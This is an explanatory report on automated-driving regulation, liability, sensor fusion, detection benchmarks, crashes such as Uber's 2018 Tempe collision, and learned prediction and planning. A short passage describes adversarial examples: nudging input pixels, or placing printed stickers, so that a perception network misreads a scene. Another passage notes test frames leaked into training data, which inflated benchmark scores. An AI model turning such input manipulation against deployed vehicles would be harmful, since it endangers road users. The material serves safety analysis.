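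The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems (ADS) share the same technical content and cover both level 3 systems and cars with no driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by lawyers at Covington, describes the main requirement, which is that a manufacturer must show that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer does this with an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The authority also audits whether the manufacturer's chosen test scenarios cover the conditions the car can reasonably be expected to meet.

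The drafters relied on these methods more than on strict tests with pass marks, as their Japanese co-chair explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes sense for learned drivers, because a developer that knows the exact tests can train a model until it passes them without making it any better in situations the tests leave out. However, the result depends heavily on the auditors' skill and on how much the manufacturer shows them.

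Proposed guidance on the regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would let a manufacturer test its system against the human benchmark by comparing it with data on a reference group of drivers, assessing its behaviour directly, or combining the two. It would not rank these methods. This is sensible while the methods are still developing, but two manufacturers could meet the same standard with evidence that is hard to compare.

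The UN rules apply equally to learned and hand-written software. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the automated-driving researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomed this "technology neutral" approach and expected it to prevent fragmented rules. The UN forum has dealt with AI more directly in separate guidance. A 2023 draft resolution, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that software updates arising from AI not significantly change a certified function without new certification. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a more recent document on AI in vehicle safety systems treats a retrained model as a new version of the system, which needs fresh validation and assessment before the manufacturer sends it to cars as a controlled update.

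That principle is hard to apply to a learned driver. Retraining can alter a network's behaviour anywhere, so a developer that retrains its model every few weeks has to test each time whether any approved function has changed significantly. Regulators also have to decide how large a change must be to count as significant.

The forum plans at least two more rounds of amendments. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

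### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles for authorised self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. British courts are familiar with this human benchmark, because a person commits careless driving by falling below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

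The EU's comparison with manually driven vehicles may be easier to pass than the British benchmark of a careful and competent driver. Ordinary traffic includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and they raise the average crash rate. If all drivers together had ten crashes per million miles and careful, competent ones had six, a driverless car with eight would beat ordinary traffic but fail the British benchmark. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because the EU regulation also directs manufacturers to consider data from competently and carefully driven vehicles when they set their own targets. Neither law identifies a group of real drivers who count as careful and competent, and the choice of group could change the target considerably.

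The British Act also goes further in assigning responsibility. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. A person sitting in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is immune from prosecution for most driving offences. A licensed operator must oversee any journey that doesn't need a person in that seat. The government has planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

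### Who pays when the software is defective

Approval rules are meant to prevent crashes, and liability rules determine who pays for the ones that still happen. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products that go on the market after that date and replaces a 1985 directive under which it was unclear whether software counted as a product.

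Under the new directive, software, including an AI system, is a product whether it comes inside a car or over the internet. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the carmaker, so a company that supplies a faulty perception network could be sued. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale.

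Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a retrained model makes a previously safe car misread temporary lane markings, the carmaker cannot defend itself by showing that the car was safe when it went on sale.

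Proof is still difficult, because an injured cyclist cannot inspect a neural network. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. In most cases, manufacturers can still argue in their defence that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. They may well try this with a large network whose failures are hard to predict, although EU countries can restrict the defence.

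A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. For a medical device, such requirements could in time include the AI Act's rules on training data. Under Section B, those rules do not directly bind a carmaker, so the cyclist would need to show a breach of vehicle law instead, and the 2022 regulation has no rule on training data.

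British law makes it simpler for injured people to get compensation, because they don't have to prove anything about the software. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

### The case for leaving vehicle AI to vehicle regulators

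Vehicle regulators already examine the whole car, so they can see what a perception error leads to. A second approval process for the AI would repeat much of that work. Lawmakers gave a similar reason for moving machinery to Section B, saying they wanted to avoid overlaps and respect the specific nature of the sector.

Some of the AI Act's general duties are also hard to apply to a driverless car. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. In a taxi without a driver, nobody is watching the road ready to intervene, and a remote assistant could not react in time to a child running out. The 2022 regulation's oversight rules are more practical. Passengers must be able to request a stop, and a remote operator, if there is one, may request a safe stop or confirm a manoeuvre while the car is stationary, but may not drive.

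The opposing argument is that vehicle regulators may overlook risks particular to AI. The European Parliament and Council list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks that the AI Act addresses in addition to ordinary product law. For example, the 2022 regulation requires a car to respond properly to wheelchair users, but a network trained on very few examples of wheelchairs could pass every test with a walking dummy and still fail on the road. Article 10 of the AI Act would require the developer to check the training data for such gaps before they caused failures in traffic.

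The machinery rules seem the better model. They leave machines with the regulators who know them, but require the Commission to add comparable AI requirements by a fixed date. Vehicle regulators are the right people to judge driverless cars, and they would do it better with a similar deadline and an explicit rule on training data.

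## Perception: from sensor signals to a description of the scene

Gaps in training data do the most direct harm in perception, because every later step relies on perception's description of the scene. If that description omits a woman stepping off the kerb, the planner will not brake for her.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. It captures enough detail to read a street sign or tell a red light from a green one, but it does not measure distance. A child nearby and an adult further away can fill the same pixels, so software has to estimate depth from clues such as how far an object shifts between images from two cameras or between successive images from one.

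Lidar measures distance directly by sending out a laser pulse and timing the echo. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. An echo from the woman 20 metres away returns after about 133 billionths of a second. Many thousands of pulses produce a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. Lidar works at night because it supplies its own light, but its beams spread apart with distance, so a faraway pedestrian may return only a handful of points. Fog and heavy rain can reduce that number further.

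Radar works similarly but uses radio waves, which pass through fog, rain and dust much better than light does. It also measures speed directly, because the frequency of the echo changes when an object moves towards or away from the car. However, its picture is coarse, so a pedestrian beside a parked van can be hard to separate from the van. *RAF* (2026), a study of sensor fusion in bad weather, notes that radar-only detectors have proved resilient in such conditions.

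Waymo's cars carry all three kinds of sensor and use a high-definition map as an extra input. The map's stored record of the road helps when visibility is poor, and it lets the onboard computer use more of its capacity for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

### A shared view from above

The sensors deliver their data in incompatible forms. A camera image is a flat grid of pixels seen from the car, whereas a point cloud is a list of positions in space. Many systems convert both into a bird's-eye view, which is a grid laid over the ground with the car at its centre. One widely studied research network, BEVFusion, does this in six steps, which Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, set out in detail:

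1. A camera network turns each image into a smaller grid of features. A feature is a list of numbers that describes one patch of the image, and training determines what the numbers represent.
2. The network estimates how far away each patch is, as a probability for each of a fixed set of distances. For the woman's patch it might give 10 percent to 19 metres, 70 percent to 20 and 20 percent to 21. It then places the patch's features at all three distances along the line of sight, multiplied by those probabilities.
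3. A lidar network divides the space around the car into small boxes, called voxels, and calculates features for each from the points inside it.
4. The program adds up the features in each vertical column, which flattens both sets onto the ground grid.
5. In each cell, the program joins the camera features to the lidar features. A further network processes the whole grid and corrects small misalignments between the two.
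6. Small networks called heads read the result. One produces a heat map of likely object centres, and others estimate each object's size, orientation and velocity.

A van may hide the woman in one image and not in the next, so many systems combine the current grid with earlier ones, after allowing for the car's own movement. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built at the chipmaker Qualcomm that uses a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide, and processes eight successive frames together.

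Their network also weights the camera and lidar branches in each cell by the inverse of the variance each branch outputs, much as a Kalman filter does. If the camera's variance is 4 and the lidar's is 1, and nothing else favours either sensor, the lidar gets 80 percent of the weight. This helps only if the network has learned to estimate the variances accurately.

Fusion also requires the computer to know where each sensor points. Narayanan and colleagues cite studies in which heat, vibration and stress on the mountings shifted the alignment between cameras and lidar by 0.5 to 2 degrees. At 50 metres, an error of 2 degrees shifts an object's estimated position about 1.7 metres sideways, which can place a pedestrian on the pavement when they are in the lane. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 specialists, mostly from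 car companies and their suppliers, and report that engineers also have to recalibrate fusion models whenever a sensor's specification changes. Skipping or postponing recalibration makes the whole system less reliable.

Waymo's equivalent is the Sensor Fusion Encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. According to Waymo, it outputs both structured, readable data, including objects and their attributes, and embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers with no assigned meaning. An embedding might reflect that the woman is looking at her phone even if the object list has no field for that. Embeddings also let engineers train perception and planning together, because the training program can trace an error in the final trajectory back through them to the encoder's weights.

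The system produces readable objects partly so that other software can check a trajectory against them. Because the planner also uses other information, an engineer who reads the object list sees only part of what influenced it. Waymo's vision-language model works alongside the encoder, but Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness.

### Objects, lanes and tracks

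The structured output might describe the woman as a pedestrian, with confidence 0.93, who is 20.1 metres ahead and 1.8 metres to the right, moving left at 1.4 metres per second, with her position accurate to 0.2 metres. The planner also needs to know where the lanes run, which traffic light applies to the car and what colour it is, and which parts of the road are free. Space where the detector found nothing is not necessarily free. The area behind a parked van contains no detected objects, but the sensors have not confirmed that it is empty.

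A simple detector processes each frame separately, so a separate program, the tracker, links its detections across frames. The tracker predicts where each known object should be now and matches the predictions to the nearest new detections. It then updates each object's position and speed, often with a Kalman filter. The tracker starts a new track for any unmatched detection and usually keeps an unmatched track for a few frames, in case something has briefly hidden the object, before deleting it.

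A self-driving car needs the track's history to recognize that a person is walking across the road. A car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, repeatedly lost this history before it killed a pedestrian on 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

The car had one lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and a human operator behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit at night, away from any crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

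| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
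| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It then either treated the object as stationary or assumed a typical goal for its new class, such as following the lane. As the woman walked across the road, the software never had a long enough history under one label to predict that she would continue. It also never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, the software was designed to assign no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it could predict a crossing only from a continuous record of their movement.

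The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. Under the limits Uber had set for automatic braking, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop, including the distance it would travel while the brakes built up force.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within those limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, and the operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators. Uber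 later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake hard even if that would only make a collision less severe.

### How engineers score a detector

Engineers test a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. They can measure how well two boxes match by intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a car occupies a rectangle 2 metres wide and 4 metres long, and the detector's box is the right size but 1 metre too far forward. The boxes share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the score is 0.6. A test might count anything above 0.5 as a match.

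Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians and the detector reports five, of which three match real people. Precision is the share of reports that are right, here 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, here 3 out of 4, or 75 percent. Engineers can raise recall by accepting reports with lower confidence scores, but precision then usually falls and the car brakes more often for pedestrians who aren't there.

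Average precision combines precision and recall. To calculate its simplest form, engineers sort the reports from most to least confident and note the precision at each correct one, counting only the reports up to that point. If the first, second and fourth reports are right, the precision at those points is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The pedestrian the detector never found counts as zero, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 69 percent. Averaging this figure over all object classes gives the mean average precision, or mAP.

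The best-known public test of this kind is nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains its rules. A detection matches an object of the same class if the distance between their centres on the ground is within a set limit, and mAP averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A second measure, the nuScenes Detection Score, gives half its weight to mAP and the other half to errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes, such as whether a car is parked.

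*StereoMV2D* (2025), a recent camera-only system, reached 53.5 percent mean average precision (mAP) on the test scenes and a detection score of 62.0 percent. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026), which combines cameras with lidar, reached 72.5 percent mAP and a detection score of 74.4 percent. It lists 65.5 percent mAP for a widely used lidar detector.

These scores are meaningful only if the test scenes are new to the model. Shahbaz and Agarwal (2026), in *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection*, found that 44 of the 50 test frames in another public competition were also in the released training and validation data. Their detector scored 0.85, or 0.89 when they gave those 44 frames extra weight in training. When they replaced its answers on those frames with the released labels, the score was 0.99.

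### Stopping from 65 miles an hour

A car on a freeway at 65 mph covers 29 metres per second. If the brakes take half a second to act, it travels 14.5 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 29² / (2 × 6), or 70 metres, so the car needs about 85 metres to stop. The nuScenes test counts vehicles only within 50 metres and pedestrians only within 40, so a perfect score would not show that a detector finds obstacles early enough to stop on a freeway.

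Detection gets much harder with distance. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Objects missed by both detectors made up 5.2 percent of those within 10 metres and 58.3 percent of those beyond 50 metres. Many of the distant objects were probably partly hidden or well away from the car's path, so most of those misses may not have mattered.

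A detector's misses come in runs when they share a cause, such as low sun behind an obstacle or a pedestrian's coat that matches the wall behind her. Detectors with the same average accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how often they miss an obstacle many frames in a row. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 5 percent of frames. If each miss were independent, it would miss ten frames in a row about once in 10<sup>13</sup> attempts. If each miss had a 90 percent chance of leading to another, this would happen about 2 percent of the time. If every miss had the same lasting cause, it would happen up to 5 percent of the time.

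At ten frames a second, ten consecutive misses last one second. If a detector immediately finds a stationary car 100 metres ahead, the self-driving car can stop with 15 metres to spare. If the detector misses it for the first second, the self-driving car hits it at about 29 mph. Average frame accuracy is therefore a poor measure of safety. A more useful test would measure how long a detector loses objects that are in the car's path and within its stopping distance.

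### Where learned perception fails

Small and uncommon objects are harder to detect than cars. For each class, Cao and colleagues report the percentage of objects that both detectors found, that only one found, and that neither found.

| Object | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Truck | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 |
| Pedestrian | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 |
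| Traffic cone | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 |
| Bicycle | 21.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 | 46.0 |
| All objects | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 |

The scoring somewhat exaggerates the difference. The comparison required an overlap of at least 0.3, and a box 60 centimetres wide that is 35 centimetres out of place scores only 0.26. The detector therefore found some of the pedestrians counted as missed but placed them slightly wrong, an error that would hardly affect the score for a truck. The table also leaves out the rarest objects on the road. The nuScenes test covers only ten classes, so overlooking a fallen ladder doesn't lower a detector's score.

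Weather is the best-studied form of distribution shift. Zhao and colleagues compared the mAP (in percent) of detectors on nuScenes scenes with artificial snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight.

| Detector | Sensors | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 34.7 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.4 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
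| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| SARFusion | Both | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

Snow almost disabled the camera detector, while fog lowered the lidar detector's score the most. In sunlight, the camera detector lost nothing and the lidar detector lost five points, which is odd because glare is mainly a problem for cameras. The weather was simulated, so the results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training and test scenes also come from the same two cities, so a high score does not establish that a detector would work in another city.

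In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) studied how perception errors affect a car's behaviour. They simulated various weather conditions for a cruise-control system that relied on cameras and trained networks, and examined 45 scenarios in which it became unsafe. Their correction method learns from data which real situations could produce a given network output, and the controller then acts as if the most dangerous of them were real. For example, if the network reports a car 30 metres ahead but the true distance in fog could be from 22 to 35 metres, the controller brakes as if it were 22. This made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe and lengthened journeys in those scenarios by only 2.8 percent on average. It failed in the other 12, where the learned range of possibilities was probably also wrong.

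Thin obstacles are hard to detect, even for cars with several kinds of sensor. If neighbouring lidar beams diverge by 0.4 degrees, they are 21 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and a horizontal chain can hang between them without returning an echo. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), its cars had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. In May 2025 the company recalled the older software on 1,212 vehicles, all of which had received an update by December 2024.

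Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system either detected the barriers or responded to them, so outsiders cannot tell how much perception was at fault. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, which is a weaker claim than saying it fixed the problem.

An attacker can also cause errors deliberately. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, and an attacker can use the same mathematics to adjust the input so that the error grows. For example, suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with weights of plus or minus 0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the most harmful direction moves the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.01. Large networks are more complicated than a single sum but can respond to small changes in a similar way.

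Engineers call such an input an adversarial example. On the road, an attacker would need something physical, such as a printed sticker, that works from many distances and angles. Lidar gives some protection because a sticker on a stop sign hardly alters the sign's shape in a point cloud, but it does not help the car read the sign.

The last problem is overconfidence. Confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.9 are real. If only 70 are, the network is overconfident, and software that relies on its scores will treat too many false detections as real. Engineers can measure calibration on test data, but it can worsen under a distribution shift. In one of the foggy simulations by Miao and colleagues, the network gave a nearby vehicle a lower score, which could serve as a warning. In another, it missed the vehicle altogether, so there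 was no score to provide one. A car therefore also needs a way to detect when its sensors are no longer providing reliable data, and the evidence that this detection can fail comes mostly from Tesla.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance system in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Its main product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a level 2 system, so a person must watch the road. Waymo considers lidar and radar essential for a car with no driver.

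The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has examined nine crashes, one fatal, in which Tesla's system was active and visibility was poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In other crashes that NHTSA identified from Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to its warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

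In March NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Nine crashes in a fleet this large do not give a crash rate, and NHTSA did not compare these cars with similar ones that had radar. The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data had kept it from consistently identifying such crashes.

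Tesla argues that cameras should capture enough information if the software is good enough, because people drive with their eyes, and that cameras are much cheaper than lidar. It also argues that extra sensors can disagree with the cameras, so the computer has to choose which data to rely on. Tesla has said that its software now reads the camera's raw light counts directly, which it says eliminates the problem of glare. NHTSA had not established by March which cars had that update.

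Research gives some support to the argument about disagreement. In the artificial sunlight, TransFusion lost 11 points and scored barely higher than a detector that used lidar alone, so its cameras added very little. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector with separate camera, lidar and combined branches. It scored 70.8 percent with a working method of choosing between the branches for each object and 52.4 percent without one, while a single combined branch scored 70.7 percent.

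Having fewer sensors usually harms perception more, though. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the camera detector found 46 percent of all objects and the lidar detector 60 percent, while at least one of them found 69 percent. Combining the sensors could therefore find more objects, but a fused system cannot simply accept every report from either one, because it would also accept both sets of false alarms. Kumar and colleagues tested a fused system, BEVFusion, with degraded sensor data. It scored 68.5 percent with both sensors working. When they removed much of the lidar data, the score fell to 50.1 percent, still far above the 35.6 percent it scored with clean camera images alone. Blurring parts of the camera images lowered the combined score only to 65.7 percent.

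Engineers also seem able to reduce disagreement. Cao and colleagues turned their counts into a map of how reliable each sensor is at each position around the car, and adding it to four existing fusion detectors raised mAP by up to 1.3 points. The gain is small, but engineers can inspect the map before the car drives, which they cannot easily do with a network's weights.

None of these experiments tested Tesla's own networks, which learn from far more driving than the 700 training scenes in nuScenes. The test also rewards exact positions, which lidar measures directly and cameras have to estimate. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles show that cars with all three sensors can work at scale. Contrary to what Waymo argues, they don't settle whether cameras alone could too, because none of them were driven with cameras alone. For a car without a driver, the published evidence still favours several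 kinds of sensor, mainly because fog, snow and glare affect them differently.

Tesla's internal records could provide more evidence. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how far its system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also requested everything related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. On 6 August the agency gave Tesla more time for some of its answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

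Four weeks later, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The nine crashes involved a different product with a driver present, so they are not evidence of how a Cybercab performs. But the remedy NHTSA is examining for those crashes is an earlier warning to the driver, and nobody in a Cybercab can take over. Its system has to detect the loss of visibility early enough to stop the car.

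## Prediction and planning: from the scene to a path

Even a perfect description of the scene covers only the present, but a car travelling at 25 miles an hour needs nearly two seconds of hard braking to stop. Before choosing a path, its software therefore has to estimate where other road users will be by then.

### Predicting several futures

Prediction software outputs a probability distribution over several futures. For the woman from the earlier example, still on the kerb and looking at her phone, it might give an 85 percent chance that she stays, 12 percent that she crosses and 3 percent that she steps out and stops. The software doesn't average these paths because the average would place her a little way into the road, although she will almost certainly either stay where she is or walk all the way across.

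Forecasting each road user separately causes another error. Suppose the woman has a 30 percent chance of crossing, and an approaching van has a 50 percent chance of keeping its speed. Multiplying the two gives a 15 percent chance that she walks out in front of a van that doesn't slow down. The real chance is much lower, because drivers brake for people who are crossing, and pedestrians wait if a van isn't slowing down.

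*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo researchers, describes a network that forecasts the movements of road users together. It generates movement the way language models generate text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each movement token covers half a second of one road user's motion and records how it differs from the previous half second. There are 169 tokens, from 13 possible changes in each of two directions. A pedestrian who walks steadily in a straight line gets the "no change" token again and again. An eight-second forecast takes 16 tokens for each road user.

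The network calculates the probability of a whole future as

p(A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>T</sub> | S) = ∏<sub>t</sub> ∏<sub>n</sub> p(a<sub>t,n</sub> | A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>t−1</sub>, S)

where S is the scene so far, a<sub>t,n</sub> is the token of road user n at step t, A<sub>t</sub> is the set of everyone's tokens at that step, and ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. Each token's probability depends on what everyone did in earlier steps, but not on what the others do in the same half second. This is a reasonable simplification, because drivers generally need at least half a second to lift their foot off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes.

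For example, the network might give a 30 percent chance that the woman steps out in the first half second and a 60 percent chance that the van begins to slow. The probability of both is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. If both happen, it might then give a 90 percent chance that she keeps walking over the next half second and a 95 percent chance that the van keeps slowing. The probability of the whole one-second future is 0.18 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 15 percent.

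To make a forecast, the software randomly picks a token for each road user according to these probabilities, adds the tokens to the history and repeats until the forecast covers eight seconds. Engineers call the result a rollout. Seff and colleagues generated up to 512 rollouts from each copy of the model and grouped them into six representative futures. Predicted paths overlapped at a rate of 2.9 percent when road users could react to one another during a rollout, and 4.0 percent when the model forecast them separately.

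Rare futures are still easy to miss. If there is a 0.2 percent chance that a child will run into the road, a set of 512 rollouts will contain no such case about 36 percent of the time. Even if one rollout includes this event, reducing the set to six futures may discard that rollout.

A planner also needs predictions of how other people would react to the car's own movements. Suppose a self-driving car is waiting behind another car at a junction. In recordings, cars in this position usually move off one after the other, so a model that had learned only this correlation might predict that the front car will move whenever the self-driving car does. The planner would then rate driving forward as safe, and the car would hit the one in front.

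MotionLM guards against this mistake because each token depends only on earlier ones. Seff and colleagues also tried a version that was given the other road user's entire future path. Its main accuracy score was 8.2 percent higher than that of separate forecasts, compared with a gain of 3.7 percent for the version restricted to the past, but it would have been worse for planning.

### What Waymo gained from larger models

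Language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power, data and weights. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also holds for driving. They trained 84 models similar to MotionLM, with 900,000 to 118 million weights. The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of history and predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds.

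The error, which measures how little probability a model gave to what happened, fell roughly as a power law in C, the amount of computation used in training. Each tenfold increase in C reduced the error by about the same proportion. The best model size grew as C<sup>0.63</sup> and the best number of training examples as C<sup>0.44</sup>. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

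With the same amount of training compute, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common situations. The smaller size is convenient for carmakers because smaller models run faster on a car's computer.

The improvement was slowing at the largest scales, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than a pure power law. Some human behaviour may be unpredictable, and the data and the simplified description of the scene may also have limited the models. The study could not separate these explanations.

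Several earlier studies had found that better forecasts often do not produce better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore retrained their models briefly to follow a route and tested them in 30-second simulations, in which the models chose a new plan every tenth of a second and some of the other road users could react. The models failed fewer scenarios as training computation increased, although the range tested was too small to establish a precise law.

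A scenario counted as a failure if the model caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Two of these three conditions compare the model's progress with the human's, so the result is better evidence that larger models imitate people well than that they are safer.

The study also tested whether a planner can learn by watching other cars. Ten miles of observed driving were about as useful for training as two to three miles driven by Waymo's own vehicle. Since a car passes many others on every trip, this could provide more training data with little extra driving. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), which used Waymo's public data, likewise found that larger models of this kind performed better when they had enough data.

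### Weighing collision, progress and comfort

A traditional planner generates many candidate trajectories and chooses the one with the lowest cost. Suppose the woman is still on the kerb, and an engineer has written this cost function:

cost = 1,000 × chance of a collision + seconds lost + braking in metres per second squared

The planner compares three paths, with invented but plausible numbers.

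| Path | Chance of a collision | Seconds lost | Braking | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 25 mph | 5% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Slow to 15 mph | 0.2% | 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Stop | 0.01% | 6 | 5 | 11.1 |

The planner slows the car to 15 mph. If the engineer reduced the weight on collisions from 1,000 to below about 73, the planner would keep the car at 25 mph. If the engineer raised it above about 3,950, the planner would stop the car, and would do the same for almost everyone standing near a kerb. Real cost functions have many more terms, such as traffic rules and the distance to other vehicles, and the effect of each weight depends on the others.

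Choosing these weights means deciding how much risk to accept for a faster or smoother ride. Tesla once used an explicit, modular design because it was easier to debug. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company abandoned that design partly because "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

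A learned planner can work with a much simpler cost function. In the simulations by Baniodeh and colleagues, the network produced 128 possible paths for the car. The software chose the path that was closest on average to all the others, with an adjustable bonus for making progress. This formula had no term for collisions, so any caution had to come from the human driving that the network had learned to copy.

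### Learning to drive from recordings

Imitation learning trains a network to copy recorded human driving. The network receives a recorded scene and outputs a probability for each possible next movement, and training raises the probability of the movement the human driver made. This method needs no hand-written rules or labels.

The main weakness is that training doesn't expose the network to the consequences of its own mistakes. At each step, its input is the human driver's real past movements, even if its own last prediction was wrong. On the road, it has to continue from wherever it has taken the car. If the car drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, it is in a position that rarely appears in recordings of careful drivers, so the network's next output is more likely to be wrong and may take the car further off course. Seff and colleagues list this compounding error among the theoretical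 limits of imitation.

Small error rates can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second for 30 seconds, with a 0.1 percent chance of a mistake at each one. It will make an average of 0.3 bad decisions out of 300 if it always recovers immediately, but about 41 if it never recovers from its first mistake.

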